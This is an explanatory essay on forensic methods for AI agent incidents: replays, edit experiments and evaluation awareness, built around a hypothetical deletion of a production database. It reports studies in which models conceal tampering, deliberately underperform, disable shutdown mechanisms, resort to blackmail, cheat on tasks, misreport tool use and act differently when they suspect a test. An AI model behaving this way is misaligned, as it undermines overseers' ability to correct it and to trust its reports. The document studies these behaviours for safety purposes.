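The best argument for reading internal states comes from auditing games. In the usual version, researchers train a model to have an objective, an odd habit or a piece of knowledge, and to conceal it. An auditor who hasn't been told what it is then tries to find it, and the researchers compare how well auditors do with and without a given tool. According to Karvonen and colleagues, citing Marks and colleagues (2025) among others, activation oracles and both kinds of autoencoder have clearly helped in games like these.

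This is evidence that the states contain useful information that a transcript may lack. If a model was trained to conceal an objective, its answers to questions about that objective usually won't reveal it, and its written reasoning may not either.

The success may not carry over to ordinary incidents, though. Researchers plant these behaviours with narrow training, which may leave an unusually strong trace that is easy for a tool to find. Karvonen and colleagues note that the results can vary a lot with how that training was done. An auditor also wants to know what a model is hiding in general, and can test it as often as necessary to confirm a suspicion. The company instead wants to know which of several considerations, all possibly present in the states, led to one command.

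An auditor's approach would suit the company better if none of its three explanations were right. Somebody might have tampered with the agent's training so that it sabotages certain customers, or ordinary training might have left it with a habit that nobody has noticed. A sparse autoencoder could reveal a feature for sabotage at step 31 even if nobody was looking for one, which would give the company a fourth explanation to test.

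## Running the agent again from a recorded point

In a replay, the investigator gives the model the context it had at some point in the run and lets it continue, usually many times, to estimate how often it does the same harmful thing from there. Replays can also show what else the agent might have done, which a recomputation can't because it keeps the recorded text fixed.

### Carrying out a replay

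Suppose the company in the database example has found a backup of the full transcript. It could replay the deletion like this:

1. Choose the branch point, the last recorded step to keep.
2. Restore the context exactly as the harness sent it at that point, including any summary that had replaced older turns.
3. Restore the environment, such as the files and databases, in a sealed-off copy, because the agent may well delete something again.
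4. Decide how each tool will respond. It can run inside the copy, return the result from the original run, or pass the call to a simulator.
5. Write down what will count as a repeat of the act.
6. Run the agent many times with fresh random draws, and count the repeats.

The branch point affects what the count measures. If the company keeps everything up to step 30, the count measures how often the agent deletes the database next. If it keeps only the first 19 steps, the agent has to reach the database on its own, and many runs may never do so. A high rate from step 30 and a low one from step 19 would suggest that something in steps 20 to 30 made the deletion likely. If the reasoning for step 31 had been recorded, the company should branch before it, because an agent that has already written that it will delete the database will usually do so.

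The company should set the scoring rule before it reads any of the new runs. The rule might count any command that would delete or empty the production database within three steps, however the command is worded. Without a rule set in advance, someone who favours one explanation could decide afterwards whether to count a run in which the agent deleted a single table. The rule also has to cover runs where the agent stops to ask permission or the software crashes.

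### What the rate means

Software engineers can repeat a past run exactly using *record and replay*, which *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes as logging every unpredictable input to a program and feeding the same inputs back at the same points. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system that does this for agents. It can take some results from the record, including the model's responses, and run the rest live with new code. In a test on six recorded failures, with simulated model responses, full replays were identical 20 times in a row. The company could use such a system to check whether a new filter would have blocked the deletion command. But if the model's responses come from the record, the model makes no new choices, so the replay gives no information about what it tends to do.

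When the model does choose again, repeated replays give a rate. If 12 of 40 replays end in a deletion, then this model, in this situation and with these settings, deletes the database roughly 30% of the time, though with 40 runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 47%. The company still wouldn't know why the agent deleted the database in the original run, and the agents in the 12 replays may have had different reasons. If the company can read their reasoning, it may find that some thought they were on staging and others were following an instruction, which at least gives it explanations to check.

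A count of zero is easy to misread. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deletion in n independent replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 replays, the limit is about 9.5%, so an agent that deletes the database almost one time in ten could still go through 30 replays without deleting it. To get the limit below 1%, the company would need 299 such replays.

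The act under investigation may also be one the agent rarely takes. If an agent deletes a database once in 500 similar situations, and many customers use it, one of them will eventually lose a database and investigate. Thirty replays of that incident would probably show no deletion, even if the company had restored everything perfectly.

A zero may also occur because the replay left out whatever prompted the action. To check, the company can rerun the agent from steps where it did something routine and see whether it usually does the same again. If even those actions rarely recur, the replay is probably missing something. If the company has the model's weights, it can also compare the zero with the recomputed probability of the recorded command.

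### Filling in the lost steps

Without a backup, the company has to write replacement versions of steps 1 to 19 that fit the tool log, as it would for a recomputation. It puts each version in front of the surviving text, keeps that text fixed through step 30, and lets the agent choose step 31.

Suppose it writes some fillings in which the file from step 12 contains an instruction to clean up old databases, and others in which the file has no such instruction. In this invented example, the agent deletes the database in 24 of 40 runs with the instruction and in 2 of 40 without it. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the deletion favours an instruction, is

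(24/40) / (2/40) = 12.

The company also needs the odds that there was a clean-up instruction, ignoring the deletion. Suppose it looks through similar files and finds one with such an instruction for every 20 without. The odds are then 1 to 20, and the deletion raises them to 12 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%.

Even given the two deletion rates, 60% and 5%, it is more likely than not that the agent never read an instruction, because one was unlikely to be there to begin with. Someone who compared only the rates would probably have concluded that the agent had read one.

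The 37.5% depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- **The prior odds don't already include the deletion.** If the company chose 1 to 20 partly because a deleted database made it suspect an instruction, it has counted the same evidence twice.
- **The counts are close to the true rates.** The 2 in 40 is especially fragile. With one deletion instead of two, the answer would be about 55%, and with four it would be 23%. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 3 to 47, which puts the probability anywhere between 13% and 70%.
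- **The fillings without an instruction cover the other possibilities.** The lost steps might have included a settings file that wrongly labelled production as staging. If that was so in a tenth of the cases without an instruction, and the agent deleted the database in half of those, the ratio would fall to about 6 and the probability to 24%.
- **The fillings with an instruction are realistic.** "Delete every old database now" will probably produce more deletions than "old databases can go when nobody needs them".
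- **The surviving text fits both kinds of filling equally well.** If the agent's output in steps 20 to 30 is half as probable with an instruction as without, the odds halve as well, and the probability is again about 23%.

Running eight different wordings five times each is therefore better than running one wording 40 times, which gives a fairly precise rate for a text that the agent probably never read. If the results differ widely between wordings, the interval above is too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 40 runs were independent.

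The wordings also shouldn't all count equally. If wording i leads to a deletion at rate r(i), the rate for that kind of filling is

Σ w(i) × r(i),

where the weights w(i) add up to 1. Each weight should be proportional to how plausible the wording was in advance, multiplied by the recomputed probability of the surviving output given that wording. Suppose a blunt instruction leads to deletion 90% of the time and a mild one 30%. If they deserve equal weight, the rate is 60%. If they were equally plausible in advance but the surviving output is four times as probable after the mild one, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the rate drops to 42%.

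### Checking the restored environment

A saved copy of an environment can look complete and still behave differently from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They continued from each state with a fixed script instead of a model, so any difference between the restored copy and the live run had to come from the environment. The copies diverged in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

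The snapshots hadn't saved how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 matched. Before the fix, replays from the same snapshot had always matched one another because they all started from the same wrong position. Comparing replays with each other would not have revealed the error, so an investigator has to compare them with the original run.

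How many replays pass depends on the check. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps:

| What had to match the original run | Passed with the declared settings | Passed with random numbers reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
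| Database changes and test results only | 66 | 70 |

Most failures under the stricter check came from small differences in the expiry times of login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. Liu and Lu warn against ignoring such text, because a live agent might react to it.

Even the stricter check missed a difference that could have changed how an agent acted if it continued from the replay. For one run, both versions of the replay passed, but one had created a new token at each of 20 logins and the other had reused the same token. The program printed only the first token, so the outputs matched. When the researchers logged out and then tried that first token, one version accepted it and the other refused it.

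An agent running on a hosted model won't repeat itself exactly, even if its environment is restored perfectly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often the replayed agent takes the same action as the original, rather than claiming exact reproduction. It found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly. Replays used to estimate a rate should show the same range of behaviour as the original situation, but they don't need to match the original run step by step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure whichever of these two kinds of agreement their conclusion relies on. They found no earlier method for investigating agents that reported such a measurement.

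### When the agent does something new

A replay can use recorded tool results only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. If the agent opens a different file, the record contains no result for that call. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says a replay therefore needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls and should reset the simulated state between attempts.

A replayed agent can quickly start to act differently from the recorded run. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) replayed software-repair runs by two small models, branching at 30% and 70% of the way through. In 707 of 708 rebuilt environments, commands returned the same status codes as in the original run. Each model then continued its own run at temperature zero. One departed from its original actions in more than 90% of replays, the other in about half. From the earlier branch point, they repeated on average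 only 27% and 74% of the remaining actions, respectively, before the first difference. After that, the recorded results no longer applied to the new run.

Real tools may not return the same results as they did during the incident. A website may have changed, and the production database in the example no longer exists in its old form. Connecting the agent to live systems could also repeat the damage.

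In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. The original session helped it reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to bad behaviour.

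To test the simulator, the researchers showed a model one real ending and one simulated ending and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the simulated results look realistic, but an investigator also needs them to be correct. A simulator could invent an ordinary list of servers that omits the label "production", and the agent might then delete the database in the replay for a reason that didn't exist in the original run. Errors can also build up. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, notes that simulators can mislead the agent if they drift during a run. The company should therefore prefer a copy of the real system where it has one, and give less weight to a deletion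 that follows many simulated results.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI ran the largest test of whether replays predict real behaviour, and published an early version of the method in December 2025. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an older model, remove the last reply, and have a new model write a replacement. They count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then use the same grading instructions to count them in real conversations after the new model's release.

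OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases across three releases in which the real rate of disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while a method that used especially difficult prompts did so in 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

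The replays weren't clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they came closer than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a statistical test that the researchers had specified in advance found no overall advantage. (They had also revised the forecasts after the model's release, although before looking at the results.)

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users had asked. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real service. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would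 have been a factor of about 2.5. An investigator who replays an agent could make similar errors, since even the company that built the model did.

Investigating one incident is in some ways harder than making OpenAI's forecasts. OpenAI averaged over hundreds of thousands of conversations, so some errors could cancel out, but an investigator needs the rate for a single context. OpenAI also replayed only one reply at a time, and it says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

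People without access to private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of chats with older models. OpenAI found that 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate could help someone judge whether a behaviour is common or very rare, but they wouldn't help much with an agent that was using a particular company's servers.

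### When the model suspects a test

An agent may behave differently in a replay because it recognises that it is in one. Researchers call a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for a later experimental model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

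A model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, so a record of the agent's reasoning that never mentions testing doesn't rule out the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of six open-weight models. At the best layer, each probe ranked a random test prompt above a random real prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

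Some evidence suggests that this recognition changes what models do. Hobbhahn reports that removing it increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the corresponding internal states in Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect elsewhere.

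Replays have an advantage over invented tests here, because they begin with real text. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own sessions as real use or tests:

| Type of session | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-bench, a test of coding skill | 100% | 0% |

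These were mostly ordinary chats, though, and an agent that can explore its environment has more chances to notice that something is wrong. The clock may show the wrong month, the network may be missing, or a production server that should be busy may have no customers. The company should remove such clues where it can.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two other remedies. Limiting what a model learns about evaluations in training comes too late for an investigator. Directly suppressing the model's awareness that it is being evaluated, as Anthropic did, requires access to the internal states and changes the model under investigation.

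An agent that suspects a test may act more carefully than it did in the original run because it expects a grader to read its commands, or it may delete the database more readily because it decides the database is fake. The company can compare the deletion rate in replays where the agent mentions a test with the rate in replays where it doesn't. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the overall rate, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the agent may not mention its suspicion.

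### When the model is no longer available

A replay needs the same model, but providers regularly update and retire their models. Sometimes a provider blocks access to a model, as OpenAI did with the one that METR couldn't query after the attack on Hugging Face. The transcript may survive, but without access to the model, nobody can measure how often it would have done the same thing.

Using the successor instead can give the wrong answer. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did, though OpenAI says this doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. An investigator who replayed one of Sol's incidents with Astra might conclude that the act was a freak event or that the logs were wrong. A newer model can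 also misbehave more often. In Williams and colleagues' figures, lying about tools was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2.

Replaying an old incident with a new model is still useful for deciding whether the new model is safer. OpenAI says it turned the failures of a long-running internal model into tests, and that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

To explain the original act, the company should run its replays soon after the incident and ask the provider to keep the exact version of the model. If the weights are public, the company can save its own copy. If the provider is about to retire the model, the company can preserve some evidence of the model's tendencies by running a few hundred replays from the steps just before the deletion and saving them with any available reasoning and token probabilities. But if the company later finds the lost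 file from step 12, those saved runs can't show what the model would have done after reading it.

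## Changing one thing and running the agent again

Replays show how often an agent repeats an act, but a rate alone doesn't explain the act. To look for a cause, an investigator can change one thing in the context or the environment, run the agent again many times, and see whether the act becomes rarer. Researchers call this an edit experiment, or counterfactual re-prompting. It has five steps:

1. List the explanations that could account for the act.
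2. Find an edit for which they predict different results.
3. Make only that edit, and leave the rest of the context and environment alone.
4. Run the original and the edited version many times, with fresh random draws.
5. Count the acts in both sets by the same rule and compare the rates.

Suppose the production database in the example is named "db-main", which doesn't indicate that it is live. The company could rename it "db-production" throughout the context and the copied environment. If the agent mistook production for staging, the clearer name should prevent many of the deletions. If the agent already knew that this was production, the deletion rate should hardly change. The clean-up explanation makes no firm prediction, because an agent might follow the instruction on any server, or only on one whose data looked disposable.

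The company uses the versions of the lost steps that contain a clean-up instruction. With these, the agent deleted the database in 24 of 40 runs (60%) under the old name, and it deletes it in 12 of 40 (30%) under the new one. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) The 95% interval for the drop is about 9 to 51 percentage points. So the unclear name probably contributed to many of the deletions, though the agent still deleted a plainly labelled production database in almost a third of the runs.

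When the company removed the instruction and kept the old name, it got 2 deletions in 40 runs, a drop of 55 points. The two drops add up to 85 points, which is more than the original rate of 60%. This can happen because some deletions needed both the instruction and the unclear name, so removing either one prevented them. The company therefore can't assign each a fixed share of the blame. The rates also describe what the model tends to do from this context, so the company needs a further argument to establish what caused the deletion at step 31.

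### Finding motives in test environments

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) did this kind of investigation on models that had behaved worryingly for unclear reasons. They call it model forensics, and it is also known as model incrimination. *Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a protocol in which investigators read the model's reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. The paper applies this protocol to six environments in which models act as agents. Since nobody knows the true cause of the behaviour, it relies on independent experiments that support the same explanation.

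The paper concludes that the model Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it was inclined towards less effort. It found no sign that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but this finding is tentative because other factors may have influenced the results.

Singh and colleagues give full results for four environments:

| What the model did | Main edit | Rate before and after | Verdict |
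|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 warned investors about a company's surveillance work when asked to improve a funding email | Surveillance of people became surveillance of vehicles | 65% to 35% | Mostly ethical concern, plus several smaller reasons |
| DeepSeek R1 concealed that somebody had tampered with a maths test | The culprit became an employee instead of an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% to 7.4% | A wish to be consistent with the earlier copy |
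| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in a maths test | The instructions made the user's wishes clearer | 60.5% to 4.2% | Confusion about what the user wanted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking read a secret number from a file instead of working it out | The clues became fully reliable | 76.8% to 8.1% | Cheating when the task was hard, depending on how the reasoning began |

In the first environment, the company was based in Myanmar, and an internal legal file showed that its main client used its product to track an ethnic minority. When the researchers replaced this material with something mundane, the warnings stopped. Other edits had smaller effects. The warning rate fell to 56% with a statement in the file that the work was legal, to 54% with a statement that investors faced no risk, and to 51% without a sentence telling the model that it was in an automated workflow. The rate fell to about 3% only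 when the researchers combined edits.

The researchers also varied the email's recipient. K2.5 gave a warning in 88% of emails to the board and 65% of those to investors, but in only 29% of those to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. They conclude that the model was protecting people who were about to make a financial decision without the facts. That is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes what the email would normally cover. A letter to a landlord doesn't normally discuss clients, so K2.5 may have left out the warning partly because it would have seemed out of place.

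When K2.5 had to justify its changes to the email, it cited investor protection in 100% of the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. An investigator who counted these stated reasons would have put ethics third, but the edit that removed the ethical problem had the largest effect.

In the second environment, R1 found a note that appeared to come from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had replaced hard questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to answer a question about whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and the researchers counted "no" as deception. R1 may have answered "no" because it didn't think the question covered the note. To check, the researchers changed the note so that the copy had tampered for fun, and R1 then answered "no" in only 1 of 86 runs.

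The large drop when an employee did the tampering fits the idea that R1 wanted to be consistent, but R1 might also have trusted its own note more than an employee's. R1 expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning at similar rates in the two versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, so trust probably doesn't explain the difference. But the effect did depend on the note's wording. Removing only its last sentence, "I hope you understand why I did this", greatly reduced the deception.

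### Clarifying or removing instructions

In the third environment, R1's reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail, so its poor scores may not have been self-preservation. They looked like self-preservation because, according to the documentation, the developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50% on arithmetic and would train it to unlearn the skill.

Singh and colleagues clarified this with two sets of edits. The first removed the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed" and marked the section on consequences as meant for developers. The second moved that section to a list of changes and labelled it as removed. The consequences still applied, but the user evidently hadn't meant the model to read about them. With both sets of edits, deliberate failure fell to 4.2%. In OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

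The researchers conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the behaviour. The reasoning supports this conclusion, but the edits don't cleanly separate confusion from self-protection. A threat seems less current when its section is labelled as removed, and a prompt that doesn't mention deployment gives a model less reason to think about its own future. A model that was protecting itself might therefore also have scored higher after these edits.

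*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises a 2025 study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind. Models solving maths problems had disabled their shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the study suggested that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

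This result is good evidence against a drive to survive strong enough to override clear instructions. The effects of a weaker drive, which influenced behaviour only when instructions conflicted, could disappear after the same edit. The difference between a weak drive and none may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, because clear instructions solve the problem either way. It matters more to someone who expects to give agents unclear instructions, as most users do.

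Developers have also used edits to investigate real incidents. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI reported that it had removed parts of Grok's instructions and tested the results to find the lines responsible. These included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI had the model, the prompt and the posts, which is nearly everything an investigator could want. But it didn't report how often Grok produced such messages with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether the lines had an effect only in combination.

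### Editing the reasoning

If an investigator has the raw reasoning and can make the model continue from partway through it, they can run the same kind of experiment on single sentences. In a method from Bogdan and colleagues, the investigator cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence and has the model continue many times, then does the same from just after the sentence. The sentence's score is the difference in how often the model goes on to take the action.

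Singh and colleagues tried this on two of R1's runs in the tampering test, with 50 continuations from each point. The highest score they report is 0.207, for the sentence "However, the previous instance already did the tampering." Deception was about 21 percentage points more common in continuations that started after that sentence than in those that started before it.

That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because two sets of 50 continuations can easily differ by 20 points by chance if the true rate is near 50%. The researchers also picked out the three highest scores in each run, and the highest of many noisy scores are usually too high. They acknowledge that two runs are a limited basis for a conclusion.

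Cutting one sentence may also have little effect because the model can make the same point in the next one. Macar and colleagues deal with this by rejecting every new sentence on a given theme and drawing another in its place. When Singh and colleagues kept R1 from writing sentences that relied on who wrote the note, deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

So those sentences seem to have contributed, which supports the consistency explanation. But about 70% of the deception remained, far more than when an employee had done the tampering. Some of the author's influence may have reached the answer without appearing in the reasoning, or the filter may have missed relevant sentences.

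*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar experiment on a model that resorted to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it did so. Someone who only read the reasoning might well have taken those sentences as the motive. The experiment suggests that they didn't cause the blackmail, though it can't rule out a motive that didn't depend on them.

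### Chance and differences between models

These results may not carry over to other models. In the funding email environment, DeepSeek v3.2 never gave a warning. Changing the culprit in the tampering test cut R1's deception sixfold but cut other models' deception by half at most, and v3.2 tended to deceive more to protect the employee. However, the edits that clarified the user's wishes worked on both R1 and o3. An investigator can therefore use hypotheses and edits from research on other models, but has to measure the rates of the behavior in the model that acted.

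Another objection is that an act may result from an early random turn in the reasoning and have little to do with a motive. The secret number environment gives this some support. Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program gave the clue "higher" or "lower", which was false 30% of the time. The program also revealed where the number was stored.

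K2 Thinking's first stretch of reasoning often ran to more than 300 paragraphs and usually mentioned cheating only near the end, if at all. To see when the idea became likely, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the words "But maybe we can cheat" after each paragraph. The runs split into two groups within the first ten paragraphs. In one group the phrase became more probable and about 80% of the runs ended in cheating, while in the other it became less probable and few runs did. Runs that started by discussing the rules and the grading cheated more often than runs that went straight to the maths.

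The researchers then had the model continue from two different opening paragraphs. It cheated in 96 of 147 runs after one and in 63 of 167 after the other. The effect was even larger in K2.5, which normally cheated in 6 of 99 runs but cheated in 25 of 29 when it continued from the first paragraph of one of those six.

So chance can explain much of why one run ends in cheating and another doesn't, but not why certain openings make cheating so likely in these models, or why K2 Thinking rarely cheated when the clues were reliable. If the reasoning from an incident survives, investigators could usefully replay the run from both before and after its opening paragraph. If the act is common only in replays that start after that paragraph, they should ask what in the prompt makes such an opening likely.

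### Testing explanations automatically

Karvonen and colleagues have automated edit experiments in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it in a single response.
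3. The investigator proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits. It draws new responses after each edit, and a separate model answers the yes/no question for every one.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

The question stays the same throughout an investigation, which costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator model.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. CHIVE tried these edits:

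| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment that explains what each parameter does | 73% |
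| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

With the names "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The results with the other names make the explanation much more convincing, because the error became more common as the names more strongly suggested a lower and an upper limit. Removing the rest of the script ruled out the surrounding code as a cause.

CHIVE's report is less convincing when it treats the bug-hunting edit as refuting the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code. The edit halved the error rate, perhaps only because looking for bugs made Gemma read more carefully, but that result doesn't refute the idea. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong, and they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

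Some of the other cases look more like agent incidents. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. In another case, Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity, but when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

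### Predicting what an edit will do

Karvonen and colleagues used these cases to test the three tools for reading internal states, and none of them helped a model predict the effects of edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They scored the answers by how often Opus rated an edit that mattered above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. With only the transcript, Opus scored 0.814 on cases from Gemma. With an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

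The autoencoder's descriptions were misleading in one case. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed that setting. The predicting model had got this right without the autoencoder's descriptions, which suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, such as xqc.

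Karvonen and colleagues explain why these tools succeed in auditing games despite this result. A planted habit tends to show up in the internal states as something that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so a description of the states mostly repeats what a reader can already see. The tools in this test could only read the states, so the result isn't evidence against methods that change them.

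When the researchers trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, both improved substantially and did about as well as Opus on cases that weren't in their training data. In one test, users gave their opinion on who was to blame in a quarrel. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't.

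A different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text had mixed results, and some of the explanations were wrong but confident and specific enough to mislead stronger models that read them. An investigator might use a trained model to choose which edits to try first, but where the original model is available, testing an edit on it is more reliable than asking for a prediction.

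CHIVE would miss many incidents because it excludes behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses. Rare acts take far more runs to study. If an agent deletes a database in 2% of replays and an edit halves that rate, the company would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit may change more than the investigator intended. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether K2 Thinking cheated because it was taking a serious test, so they presented the secret number task as a casual game. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning also referred more often to hacking contests, in which finding a hidden trick is the point. This probably encouraged cheating, so the seriousness of the test may have raised the cheating rate by more than 20 points.

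An edit may also fail to change what the investigator intended. In the maths test where R1 failed on purpose, the obvious clarification was to add that the goal was to measure its maximum ability. R1 still failed deliberately in 50 of 143 runs with this clarification, and its reasoning often repeated the new sentence and then argued that it had to stay below 50% anyway. Someone who looked only at the rates would have underestimated how much confusion mattered, so it is important to read the reasoning from both the edited and the original runs.

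A strong cause can hide the effect of a weaker one. Moving the company in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed most of the model's other reasons to object, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. A small effect therefore doesn't show that a factor is irrelevant, and when there are several likely causes, it helps to test them in combination.

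If an edit makes a scene less natural, the model may suspect a test (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. In the funding email runs, K2.5 mentioned a test less than 10% of the time and behaved much the same when it did. Other models may react more strongly. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences.

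Investigators can also fool themselves by trying many edits and reporting the one that worked. If ten edits have no effect at all and each has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The best protection is to write down what each explanation predicts before running the edit, report every edit, and repeat the one with the most striking result using new runs. When Karvonen and colleagues had an agent redo each edit from a description, about 90% of the results replicated. They also excluded roughly another 10% of edits because they had changed more than one factor.

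The company's edit has some of these problems. The word "production" may make the agent more careful about any command, even if it had never been confused about the server. The database's name also appears in commands the agent wrote earlier, and the company has to change it there too or the context will contradict itself. The edited transcript then shows the agent connecting to "db-production" without hesitation, which may make it more willing to continue.

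The company could try a few more edits. Renaming the server "db-core", another neutral name, should leave the rate near 60% if only the meaning of the name matters. Renaming it "db-staging" should lead to more deletions if confusion about the server is the cause. The company could also keep "db-main" and mention elsewhere in the context that the server holds live customer data. If that too lowers the rate to about 30%, the company can be more confident that the deletions resulted from the agent's failure to recognise the server as production, and that the word "production" had no special effect.

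## From a model's tendencies to the cause of one past act

In the edit experiment on the database's name, the agent deleted the production database in 60% of runs under "db-main" and in 30% under "db-production". A customer who lost data wants to know whether this deletion would have happened under the clearer name, "db-production". The two rates can't settle that, because nobody observed the same run under both names.

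Imagine 100 runs, each with its own fixed set of random draws, and suppose somebody could carry out every run twice, once under each name. These are two of the ways the results could come out:

| Result | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion under both names | 30 | 0 |
| Deletion only under the old name | 30 | 60 |
| Deletion only under the clearer name | 0 | 30 |
| No deletion under either name | 40 | 10 |

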